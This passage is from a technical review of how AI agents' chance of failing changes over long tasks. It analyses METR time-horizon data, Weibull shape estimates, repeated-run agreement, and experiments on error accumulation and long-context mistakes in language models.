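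With such a large spread, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of tasks picked at random. The two agree at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is much shorter, because the agent must succeed on enough other tasks to make up for the hard ones it nearly always fails. Moss found that it was about a tenth as long as the typical horizon. The gap was wider for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes.

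Moss at first took METR's 80% horizons to be typical horizons. METR researchers replied that they are closer to marginal horizons, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length together, and Moss accepted the correction. But METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, far longer than Moss's marginal figure. Barry, who was building a similar model for METR, got marginal horizons about twice as long as METR's standard ones. He suspected that Moss's were so short because Moss's model treats errors in estimated human times as differences in difficulty. The gap Moss found between typical and marginal horizons is therefore probably too large to describe agents' reliability accurately.

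Whether the spread comes from difficulty or from timing errors matters much less for the interpretation of κ. A task listed at a fifth of its true length looks just like a task that is unusually hard for its length, and both flatten the success curve. If every task had a constant hazard and difficulty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with Moss's spread, κ for the whole suite would be about 0.6, the value around which Ord saw agents cluster. The differences between tasks that Moss estimated from the same data are therefore large enough to explain Ord's values even if every task has a constant hazard. The agreement doesn't prove that hazards are constant, because Moss's estimate depends on the form of the model.

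### What κ still describes

These results don't affect κ as a summary of success across the suite. If an agent takes on new tasks from the same mixture, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 still predicts its success rates better than an exponential curve does. Ord's practical correction also stands. Agents succeed more often than a constant hazard implies when tasks are longer than their 50% horizon, and less often when tasks are shorter.

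The prediction does not hold for a different mixture of tasks. In the example with two kinds of task, if a company gives the agent only easy tasks, the agent will succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks. These rates lie on an exponential curve, with κ = 1. With only hard tasks, κ is also 1, but the horizon is one tenth as long.

In a related October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, Pranay Mahendrakar argued, according to Zhao, that three accounts of agent failure describe different levels of the same data: a constant hazard, a per-step error rate that rises, and the log-logistic curve. The accounts can be compatible because failures can follow different patterns at each step of a run, over a whole task and across a suite. Mahendrakar holds that the trend in 50% horizons hardly depends on which account is right, but that every forecast at high reliability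 does. He recommends measuring each task's success rate with repeated attempts and publishing the distribution of those rates, not only their average.

Whatever its cause, a falling pooled hazard can also justify more confidence in a run that has gone well so far. In the two-kind example, a run has a 48% chance of surviving its first hour, and the survivors have a 72% chance of surviving the second. The chance rises because a run that survives the first hour is probably on an easy task, even though the agent has not become more reliable. Ord draws this distinction in his work on the Lindy effect, where survival can be evidence of robustness without causing it.

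Why the hazard appears to fall matters when someone wants to change how the agent works. Suppose one agent does the first hour of a two-hour task, a fresh copy does the second, and the handover adds no risk. If the hazard falls because an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, the second copy has to go through the risky opening period again, and the chance of success drops from 34% to 23%. If the hazard only appears to fall because the tasks differ in difficulty, the chance stays at 34%.

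Hamilton's more hopeful conclusions depend on his reading of the low κ as improvement during a task. He suggested that the way to make agents reliable might be to train them to reduce their hazard over time, as he thought humans do. If the low κ instead comes from differences between tasks, an agent could have a κ of 0.6 without ever getting better during a task. Training that made it equally good at every kind of task would then raise κ towards 1, even if it also made the agent far more reliable.

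## What repeated runs of the same task show

METR runs each agent several times on each task. A success curve uses only the overall share of runs that succeed, so it can't show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The repeated runs can, because they show whether the successes are spread across all the tasks or limited to some of them.

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs at one-hour tasks. If all the tasks are equally hard for it, each run is like a coin toss, and two runs at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time. The success curve has the same value at one hour in both cases.

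Most agents lie somewhere between these extremes. If *p* is an agent's chance of success on a particular task, two independent runs at it both succeed with probability p². Averaging over tasks of the same length gives

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

The rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed therefore exceeds the square of the single-run success rate by the variance in *p* between tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves that, for any number of runs *k*, the rate at which all *k* succeed is at least the single-run success rate raised to the power *k*. It recommends the gap between the two as a quick check for hidden differences between trials.

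In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one agent at one task are unanimous, meaning that all the runs succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this figure would be about 60% if an agent's chance of success depended only on a task's length. Most of that 60% comes from tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the agent, where unanimity is expected. By contrast, six independent runs with a success rate of one half would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time.

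### Two runs as one run through twice the hazard

High agreement between runs doesn't by itself show whether the hazard rises or falls. Zhao relates agreement to the hazard by comparing success on both of two runs of a short task with success on a single run of a longer one.

The chance that two runs at a task both succeed is the same as the chance that one run succeeds at a longer version with twice the cumulative hazard. If the hazard is constant, the longer version is twice as long. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, the longer version has to be more than twice as long, because the later minutes are safer. If the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

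The agent from the previous section shows why the comparison works. Its hazard is constant, at 0.2 per hour on easy tasks and 2 per hour on hard ones. Two runs at the same one-hour task both succeed 67% of the time if the task is easy and 2% if it is hard, or 34% overall. The agent also succeeds on 34% of two-hour tasks, so the comparison gives a factor of two in task length. This is correct for a constant hazard, even though the agent's success curve suggests a steeply falling one.

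In Zhao's frailty model, where *Z* is a task's frailty, *k* the within-task shape and *s* a scale, the chances of one success and of two are

p = e^(−Z·(t/s)^k)

p² = e^(−2Z·(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance of a single success on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If frailty has the same distribution at every length, averaging over tasks gives

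S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

where S₂(t) is the chance that two runs at a task of length *t* both succeed. On a time axis that counts doublings (a base-2 logarithmic scale), multiplying *t* by 2^(1/k) means moving 1/k units to the right. The two-run curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted to the left by 1/k doublings. A shift of one doubling corresponds to a constant hazard, a longer shift to a falling hazard and a shorter one to a rising hazard.

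For a log-logistic success curve with slope β, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)), where k is the within-task shape. The table gives this chance for β = 0.8 and three values of k that all produce the same success curve.

| Within-task shape *k* | Hazard during a task | Chance that two runs at *t* = *h* both succeed | Length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
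|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 33.3% | 0.42 *h* |
| 1 | Constant | 36.5% | 0.50 *h* |
| 2 | Rises | 43.1% | 0.71 *h* |

A falling hazard and a constant hazard differ by only about three double successes per hundred tasks, so an analyst needs many tasks to tell them apart, and has to use tasks of all lengths instead of only those near the horizon.

Economists faced the same problem with data on how long things last, such as spells of unemployment. Bo Honoré showed in 1993 that observing several spells for each person can separate a real fall in the chance of finding work from differences between people. Zhao needs stronger assumptions because repeated runs of an agent contain less information. Both runs at a task have the same length, and nobody records when a failed run went wrong.

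### Estimating the shift

The first step is to calculate, for each task, the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, both runs succeeded in 6 of the 15 pairs, or 40%. Squaring the success rate of 4/6 would give 44%, which is too high on average because squaring also pairs each run with itself, and those pairs always match.

Zhao's estimator first fits METR's usual logistic curve to the agent's success rates. It then fits a second curve with the same slope to the shares of double successes, so only the second curve's position can change. The horizontal distance between the two curves estimates 1/k.

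For Claude Opus 4.6 in TH1.1, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.42 with each doubling of task length. At any given length, the log-odds that two runs both succeed are about 0.22 lower than the log-odds that a single run does. Requiring both runs to succeed therefore shortens the 50% horizon by 0.22/0.42, or about 0.53 doublings. In this fit, the horizon falls from 11 hours 4 minutes to about 7 hours 40 minutes. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to 5 hours 32 minutes.

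A Weibull hazard can't rise during one part of a task and fall during another, so Zhao also proves a result for cumulative hazards of any form. Suppose the hazard on a typical task is 1% per minute for the first hour and 0.5% afterwards. The cumulative hazard reaches 0.6 after one hour and 1.2 after three. Two runs of a one-hour task then both succeed as often as a single run of a three-hour task does, and the two task lengths are 1.58 doublings apart. If the hazard is instead 0.5% per minute for the first hour and 1% afterwards, the cumulative hazard at one hour is 0.3 and doubles by 90 minutes, so the distance is 0.58 doublings.

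In general, if the average hazard since the start of a task never rises, the distance is at least one doubling at every length. A shorter distance at even one length rules out such a hazard, including one that is constant or falls throughout. It doesn't show that the hazard rises everywhere, because a hazard could fall for an hour and then climb. An estimate above 1 wouldn't prove that the hazard falls, either, because the estimator averages over tasks of many lengths, and the distance could be less than one doubling at some of them.

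This version drops the assumption of a Weibull hazard within each task, but the estimator still has to measure distance from some curve, and Zhao uses the log-logistic.

### What METR's runs show

Zhao applied the estimator to both of METR's public releases, which contain 41,629 runs in TH1.0 and 24,008 in TH1.1. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so a result that appears in both is not an independent replication. Zhao excluded runs that ended in a fatal error and included only models that attempted at least 60 tasks more than once. Zhao computed the intervals by resampling whole families of similar tasks 1,000 times. Zhao also reports separate results for models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, labeled "frontier models" in the paper. TH1.0 has five of these models and TH1.1 has ten.

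Runs that METR launched together might agree because they shared a technical fault. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, where a gap of more than an hour between start times marked a new batch. The table gives the results for four models, with 95% intervals.

| Model and release | 1/k, all pairs of runs | 1/k, pairs from different batches | *k*, different batches |
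|---|---|---|---|
| o3, TH1.0 | 0.39 (0.18–0.71) | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 2.6 |
| o3, TH1.1 | 0.52 (0.29–0.85) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) | 2.2 |
| GPT-5, TH1.0 | 0.27 (0.12–0.48) | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, TH1.1 | 0.46 (0.26–0.76) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, TH1.1 | 0.74 (0.51–1.07) | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 0.53 (0.29–0.93) | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) | 1.8 |

A falling hazard would show up as an interval entirely above 1. Zhao found none among more than 600 intervals for different models and selections of tasks and runs, but stresses that this doesn't prove that hazards never fall. The intervals also share much of their data, so their large number adds little evidence.

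The results count strongly against the simplest reading of the Weibull fits. If all tasks of equal length were equally hard, *k* would equal κ, and an agent with κ = 0.6 would have a single-run 50% horizon 3.2 times as long as its two-run horizon. For Opus 4.6, whose κ is about 0.5, the ratio would be 4. The measured ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 1.4, and even the upper end of the interval for all pairs is only 1.9.

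For the strongest models, Zhao's estimates suggest a rising hazard. With pairs from different batches, all five frontier models in TH1.0 have intervals entirely below 1. In TH1.1, only five of the ten frontier models have enough such pairs, and three of those have intervals entirely below 1. The intervals for the other two, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, extend slightly above 1. The five TH1.0 results are weaker evidence together than five independent results would be, because the models attempted largely the same tasks, and Zhao did not correct for testing several models at once. For o3 and GPT-5 in TH1.0, the success curve already suggested a rising hazard, with a slope β above 1.

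The chance that four runs at the same task all succeed gives a similar answer. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría fitted curves to this chance in an October 2026 preprint, *The reliability gap*. According to Zhao, the preprint found that the 50% horizon for four successes was on average 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. In Zhao's model the ratio is 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard would make the four-run horizon four times shorter, and the measured ratios correspond to a 1/k of 0.61 and 0.63. Merlet Echavarría treated the ratio as a measure of reliability and didn't model how the hazard changes within a task. Both calculations use the same runs, so the agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on Zhao's choice of models and fitting method.

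Results from three runs allow a partial test of the Weibull model. If it is correct, the three-run curve should lie log₂ 3, or about 1.58, times as far from the single-run curve as the two-run curve does. The estimates of 1/k from double and triple successes differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models in TH1.1 and 3 of 31 in TH1.0, but for only one frontier model. A few such differences would arise by chance, but 5 of 20 is more than expected if the Weibull model were exactly right for all of them.

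### Dependence on how METR timed the tasks

The result for TH1.1 disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that human baseliners completed and METR could therefore time. None of the ten frontier models then has an interval entirely below 1, compared with nine of ten when all tasks are included. In TH1.0 the count falls from five of five to three of five. (These figures use all pairs of runs.)

Part of the reason may be that few long tasks remain when those with estimated human times are excluded. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. Without the other 26, there is little data beyond the horizons of the strongest agents, and the intervals become wider.

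But wider intervals can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates also move towards 1. Across all eligible models in TH1.1, the median 1/k is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the human-timed tasks, and 0.98 with only the tasks that have estimated times, though fewer models qualify for that last comparison. Oddly, both groups of tasks give a higher median than the two combined.

A difference in difficulty between the groups could explain this. The tasks with estimated times include those that no baseliner completed, so they may be unusually hard for their length. They also make up most of the long tasks. Combining them with easier, mostly shorter tasks would make the overall success curve steeper than the curve for either group. On a steeper curve, the same vertical gap between single and double successes covers a shorter horizontal distance, so 1/k would be too low. Random errors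 in the estimated times could also have raised 1/k for the tasks that have them. Zhao mentions both the mix of tasks and timing errors as possible causes but doesn't establish either.

Zhao did not repeat the strongest analysis, which uses pairs from different batches in TH1.0, on human-timed tasks alone. The TH1.1 result disappears under that restriction, and it is unclear whether the five TH1.0 intervals below 1 would still be below 1.

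### Other ways the estimate could be wrong

Runs of the same task can be correlated because some faults affect several runs at once. The runs then succeed or fail together more often, which looks like a difference in difficulty between tasks and makes the estimate of 1/k too small. This could make a constant or even a falling hazard appear to rise. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of just 0.1 between runs of the same task gives an estimate of 0.37 when the true 1/k is 0.5.

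To look for such faults, Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. For the frontier models in TH1.1, the estimated excess correlation within a batch was −0.11, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.07. Moving any of these models' estimates to 1 would take a correlation of at least 0.26. In TH1.0, the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.82, and a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the model, would be enough to move the estimate to 1. The test is therefore uninformative for TH1.0, where only the pairs from different batches protect against such faults. Those pairs don't protect against a problem that lasts through several batches, such as a misconfigured tool that nobody fixes for a month.

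*Selective reruns.* The number of runs varies between tasks, and the analysis needs at least two runs per task. If METR chose some tasks to rerun based on difficulty, the mix of easy and hard tasks could change with task length in the data even if it did not in the suite. In Zhao's two examples of such selection, the estimates are 1.14 and 1.73 when the true value is 1, an error that would hide a rising hazard. Other patterns of reruns could make the estimate too low.

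Dropping tasks that every model solves or that none does, a common way of cleaning benchmark data, has a similar effect. Analysts sometimes do this because such tasks don't help to rank models. In another of Zhao's examples, it raises the estimate from 1 to 1.69 because it removes exactly the tasks on which runs agree. Zhao reports results with such filters only for comparison.

Random errors in the recorded human times flatten the success curve. On a flatter curve, the same vertical gap covers a longer horizontal distance, so 1/k comes out too high and a rising hazard is harder to detect. Zhao used the noise model that Barry developed for METR to estimate that removing the errors would lower the frontier models' median 1/k from 0.52 to 0.43 in TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 in TH1.0.

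That correction may go too far. It assumes that a recorded time is the true time plus a random error, as when one unusually slow person sets a task's length. But an expert might record "four hours" for a group of tasks whose true lengths scatter around four hours. Errors of this second kind, called Berkson errors, leave the shift unchanged, and the data can't show which kind is more common.

A systematic error could arise if omitting failed human attempts makes long tasks look too short. This would compress the time axis at the long end and make 1/k too low. The check on failed attempts described earlier suggests that the omission changes the shape by less than about 10%, far too little to move an estimate from 0.5 to 1.

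The estimator assumes that the success curve is log-logistic. If the true curve has a different form, the estimator compares double successes with the wrong curve, and Zhao has no general limit on the resulting error. Zhao also tried a flexible curve that assumes only that success never increases with task length. All the intervals for 1/k then included 1, but they were too wide to be informative.

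The plateau that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also departs from the log-logistic, but it is unlikely to matter much for the frontier models. When Zhao used only tasks of at least eight minutes, four of five frontier models in TH1.0 and nine of ten in TH1.1 still had intervals below 1.

### Two readings of a shape above 1

Suppose that none of these problems is serious and *k* is above 1 for the strongest agents. If short tasks behave like the opening parts of long ones, the hazard then rises as an agent works through a task. This could happen, for example, if errors accumulate until the agent can no longer repair them.

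However, the estimates imply a very steep rise. With GPT-5's *k* of 3.3 in TH1.0, the hazard would increase almost fivefold each time the elapsed time doubled. The interval is wide, but even at its lower end, a *k* of about 1.9, the hazard would nearly double.

A rising hazard in Zhao's sense also doesn't have to come from accumulating errors. Suppose each hour of human work has a 20% chance of containing an obstacle that an agent can never overcome, such as a file format it can't read. The agent then succeeds on 64% of two-hour tasks. Every run of a given task has the same result, so two runs also both succeed on 64% of them. The shift is zero, and *k* is infinite. An infinite *k* is correct for each individual task, because the hazard is zero until the agent reaches an obstacle, where failure is certain. But the agent doesn't get worse as it works, and for someone who doesn't know where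 the obstacles are, the risk is the same in every hour. An agent that behaved identically in every run would also have an infinite *k*, wherever in a task it tended to fail.

The other reading does not assume that short tasks resemble the start of long ones. *k* then measures how the total risk of a task grows with its length, but not when during the task the risk occurs. A *k* of 2 means that a task twice as long has four times the cumulative hazard. This would happen if the hazard per minute were constant within every task but twice as high in a two-hour task as in a one-hour task. The hazard could even fall during each task if longer tasks were sufficiently harder from the start.

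Longer tasks could well be harder in this way. They may need a better plan or rarer knowledge, and METR avoids long tasks that an agent could split into independent short ones. An agent that lacks the necessary knowledge will fail repeatedly, which would also explain why its runs so often have the same outcome. Very high values of *k* are easier to believe if they reflect this difference between tasks than if they describe how the risk changes during a single task.

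METR's data fit both readings equally well, because each task appears at only one length. To choose between them, Zhao proposes running agents several times on each of several opening sections of the same task, from short to long, and planting errors along the way to see whether the agents recover.

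## Experiments that follow errors step by step

METR records whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. Other researchers have tracked errors within a run in two ways. Some give a model a long series of simple steps, each with a known right answer, and check every step. Others read the logs of failed software runs to find the mistake that caused the failure.

### Dating a failure

To calculate a hazard from such records, a researcher has to choose how to measure progress through a task. Most of these studies count the agent's steps or the length of its output, whereas METR's curves use the time a human would take. This choice can change whether the hazard appears to fall. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal error at every step. It takes 30 steps to do the work a person would do in the first hour of a task, and 10 steps to do the work of the second hour. Its hazard per step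 is constant, but its hazard per hour of human work falls by two thirds.

A mistake also doesn't always cause a failure. The training data for Scout, a system described in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), include 829 failed runs at command-line tasks with 6,257 incorrect steps, or about 7.5 per run. The 259 failed runs at software-repair tasks have about 2.8 per run. Agents can undo many mistakes, so the first incorrect step in a failed run may not be the one that caused the failure.

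*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, records when each agent made the decisive error, when it could no longer recover, and when the first sign of failure appeared. The median gap between the first two was one step, while visible signs typically appeared about ten steps after the error. A survival analysis needs the time when recovery became impossible, because the run could still succeed until then. Dating failures by their first visible sign would place them too late and make the start of a run look safer than it is.

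Automatic diagnosis can make the same error. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a tool that searches the logs of coding agents for the earliest decisive mistake. The tool is less reliable when that mistake is a bad plan at the start, because every later step follows from the plan and the agent's behavior never visibly changes from correct to incorrect. It sometimes picks the step where the damage is most obvious instead of the step that caused it.

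### A task with nothing to plan

Artificial tasks avoid most of these problems. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan. They designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

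The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would complete 15 turns without a mistake in 86% of its runs.

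Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy turn by turn, checking whether each new total followed correctly from the model's previous one, so that an old mistake did not count again. Accuracy fell as the runs went on, and it fell faster for smaller models. Some of the early fall may come from the sums getting harder. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition, whereas after 100 turns the total is typically in the hundreds.

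### Errors that lead to more errors

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model became. They call this effect self-conditioning, and they think it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

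The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, but they also became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their past answers were all right or all wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text, or that removing earlier reasoning from the record may weaken its influence. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking Gemma 3 to check its previous total helped at first, but the checks filled up its context (the text it can take into account), and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. Showing the model only its most recent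 turns helped, but this works only for tasks where older turns don't matter.

Self-conditioning can raise the hazard only if a run can still succeed after a mistake. When the running total has to be right at every turn, the first mistake is a failure, so every run that hasn't failed contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so soon. In software work, agents repair many of their mistakes, so a run can contain several and still succeed. If each mistake makes the next more likely, the hazard can rise.

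An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to state how many it had processed, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. In one experiment, Serval raised the count in the model's latest answer by ten at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

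After the false count, the model kept adding one correctly, so it made no further mistakes under the rule that Sinha and colleagues used to score single turns. But it never corrected the false count. If the error rate is constant, this failure to recover makes the hazard higher but doesn't make it rise during the task.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three tests of AI agents for cases where agents kept repeating their own mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that doesn't know how to get past an obstacle will also repeat itself. Planting errors can separate these explanations, but Sinha and colleagues didn't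 do so in this analysis.

Coding agents now rarely get stuck in loops of failed edits, the most obvious kind of repetition. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 4% of cases with recent models, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in an earlier study on a different set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues also saw repeated failed actions drop between GPT-4 and o1.

### Longer and more crowded contexts

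Accuracy can also fall as a task gets longer when the history contains no errors. In the running-sum task, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when all their past answers were correct. Serval's ledger shows which parts of a task are affected. The table gives the errors from 20 runs. Serval repeated the runs on a second computer and got similar results.

| What the model had to do | Errors up to step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
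|---|---|---|
| Keep count of the records | None | None |
| Recognize a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Recognize a code from 150 steps earlier | – | 20 of 80 |
| Recognize a code from 300 steps earlier | – | 8 of 80 |
| Avoid reporting a new code as a duplicate | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

Overall, the hazard of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The later steps were harder because they included codes from much further back and because each new code had to be compared with more old ones. The model did not get worse at recognizing codes it had seen recently. Earlier errors do not explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps at which the model had not yet made a mistake of any kind, it made 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it, though these are small numbers.

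Irrelevant text disrupted the model's counting much more than length alone. The model never lost count in 8,000 ordinary steps, but it lost count in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. In a later test of 200-step runs, the irrelevant text caused errors in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact reminder of the count came before every message. A single reminder after the first error was less effective. Of 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and four of those later lost it again.

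Stronger models can handle much longer tasks. In another version of the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could handle only a few words without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, could handle more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

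Newer models still lose accuracy with length on even simpler tasks. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes tests in which leading models had to copy strings of zeros and ones, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long, and convert lists of 200 to 500 items. Every model became less accurate as the input grew. Accuracy also fell when strings of the same length consisted of more near-copies of a short pattern, so similar passages seem to cause errors, much as the accumulated codes did in Serval's ledger.

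Reasoning does not always help here. In *SepSeq* (2026), a version of Qwen3-30B without reasoning copied every sequence of up to 256 numbers correctly, but only 14% of those with 257 to 512. The reasoning version began to fail on shorter sequences.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured how accuracy depends on task length for five leading models of 2025, without tools. The tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. On the letter task with a 13-letter alphabet, GPT-5 got half of the strings right at a length of 167 letters, Grok 4 at 55 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 16. These strings are far too short to fill a model's context.

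An exponential decline did not fit the data for any of the 19 combinations of model and task, because accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped more sharply. Of the four alternative curves the researchers tried, the "stretched exponential", another name for the Weibull curve, fitted best in 14 cases.

The sharpness of the drop gives an idea of the shape parameter. If the hazard were constant, the gap between the lengths at which accuracy is 80% and 20% would be 2.0 times the length at which it is 50%. Hou and colleagues measured ratios between 0.61 and 1.55, which correspond to Weibull shapes of about 3.1 to 1.3. A random generator produces the problems, so those of equal length probably differ much less in difficulty than METR's tasks do. Mixing easy and hard problems should therefore lower these shapes less than it lowers the shapes estimated from METR's tasks.

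Hou and colleagues scored whole answers, not individual positions, so these shapes don't prove that errors become more likely towards the end of an answer. A long string might make every letter harder from the start. Splitting the work did help, though. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied strings of symbols in one go, it got half of them right at a length of about 80. That length rose to 136 when it processed each string in two separate pieces, and to 155 with three. If the hazard had fallen during each piece, splitting would have been harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, gained less because it often made mistakes when dividing the strings or combining the results.

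### Early failures and learning

Most of the evidence for early failure comes from software. In *Failure as a Process*, the failed runs had a median of 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. A falling hazard could produce this pattern, but so could a constant one. If every run lasted 27 steps and the hazard never changed, half of the decisive errors would come within the first 11 steps for an agent that fails half of its runs, and within the first 7 for an agent that fails 90% of them. Early errors therefore suggest a falling hazard only if the agents also succeeded fairly often. To estimate the hazard, an analyst would need to include the successful runs and separate easy tasks from hard ones.

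Misunderstandings and broken set-ups do happen early. *RepoLaunch* lists failures where the agent never works out how to run the program it is supposed to repair, and failures where it writes a test that doesn't reproduce the fault. Not finding the right place in the code was one of the main reasons agents failed on Linux.

Better models get past these early stages more often. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) classifies failures on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by the first stage the agent did not complete correctly. In more than half of its failed runs, Nemotron-3 30B never found the right file. In most of their failed runs, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the larger Nemotron-3 550B found the right file and lines but did not write a correct fix.

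If early misunderstandings were the main reason for a κ below 1, κ should rise towards 1 as agents improve. Fits to METR's data show no such rise, which suggests that something else, such as differences in difficulty between tasks, keeps κ low.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) is the closest thing to an ordinary survival study of AI agents, and it shows a different kind of early failure. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. The event counted was taking the small reward, which is a decision to stop waiting rather than an error in carrying out a task.

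The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight mostly small or older models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They drew Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of runs still going at each step without assuming a formula for the hazard. They also fitted a discrete-time hazard model, a logistic regression that estimates a waiting agent's chance of taking the reward at the next step. About 6% of the agents took the reward at the start and about 17% took it at some point, so the average hazard after the first step was about 0.6% per step.

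That is a steep fall, but it is measured across different models and instructions. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, failed early especially often, and the researchers told some agents to behave like children or to crave the treat. The hazard may have fallen only because the least patient agents stopped first. Bogdanov and colleagues included the model and instructions in their regression, which adjusts for these differences but not any others.

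A hazard could also fall because an agent learns as it works. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task with practice, whereas the models in their experiment got worse. In Serval's ledger, the error rate for copying codes and adding numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout the run, so practice made no visible difference. But there is almost nothing to learn in either task after the first few steps. An agent that spends an hour exploring an unfamiliar program might make fewer mistakes in the second hour, but these experiments can't test that.

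### From simple tasks to software work

The clearest evidence that the hazard rises step by step comes from small models that answer without reasoning, and the effect shrinks quickly as models get larger. After step 173 of Serval's ledger, the hazard of a first error in recognizing duplicates was 1.3% per step for Qwen3-8B, 0.16% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. The agents with the longest horizons in METR's data are far more capable than any of these models. They also reason before acting, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models.

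Software work also gives an agent more chances to recover from errors. In the running-sum task, the model gets no feedback when its total is wrong, but a programmer's tests can reveal a faulty edit within seconds. An agent with a command line can also write a short program to add up 2,000 numbers or copy a file, so its accuracy without such tools matters less.

However, software work has sources of error that the simple tasks leave out. The agent has to choose its own plan, and a bad plan may produce no error message for a long time. Its context also fills with program output and old attempts, which might distract it as the irrelevant text distracted Qwen3-8B. There is little direct evidence that a crowded context affects when coding agents fail. The SWE-bench study compared several ways of managing a context of 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the stages at which runs failed hardly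 changed. But most SWE-bench problems are much shorter than METR's longest tasks, where a crowded context could still matter.

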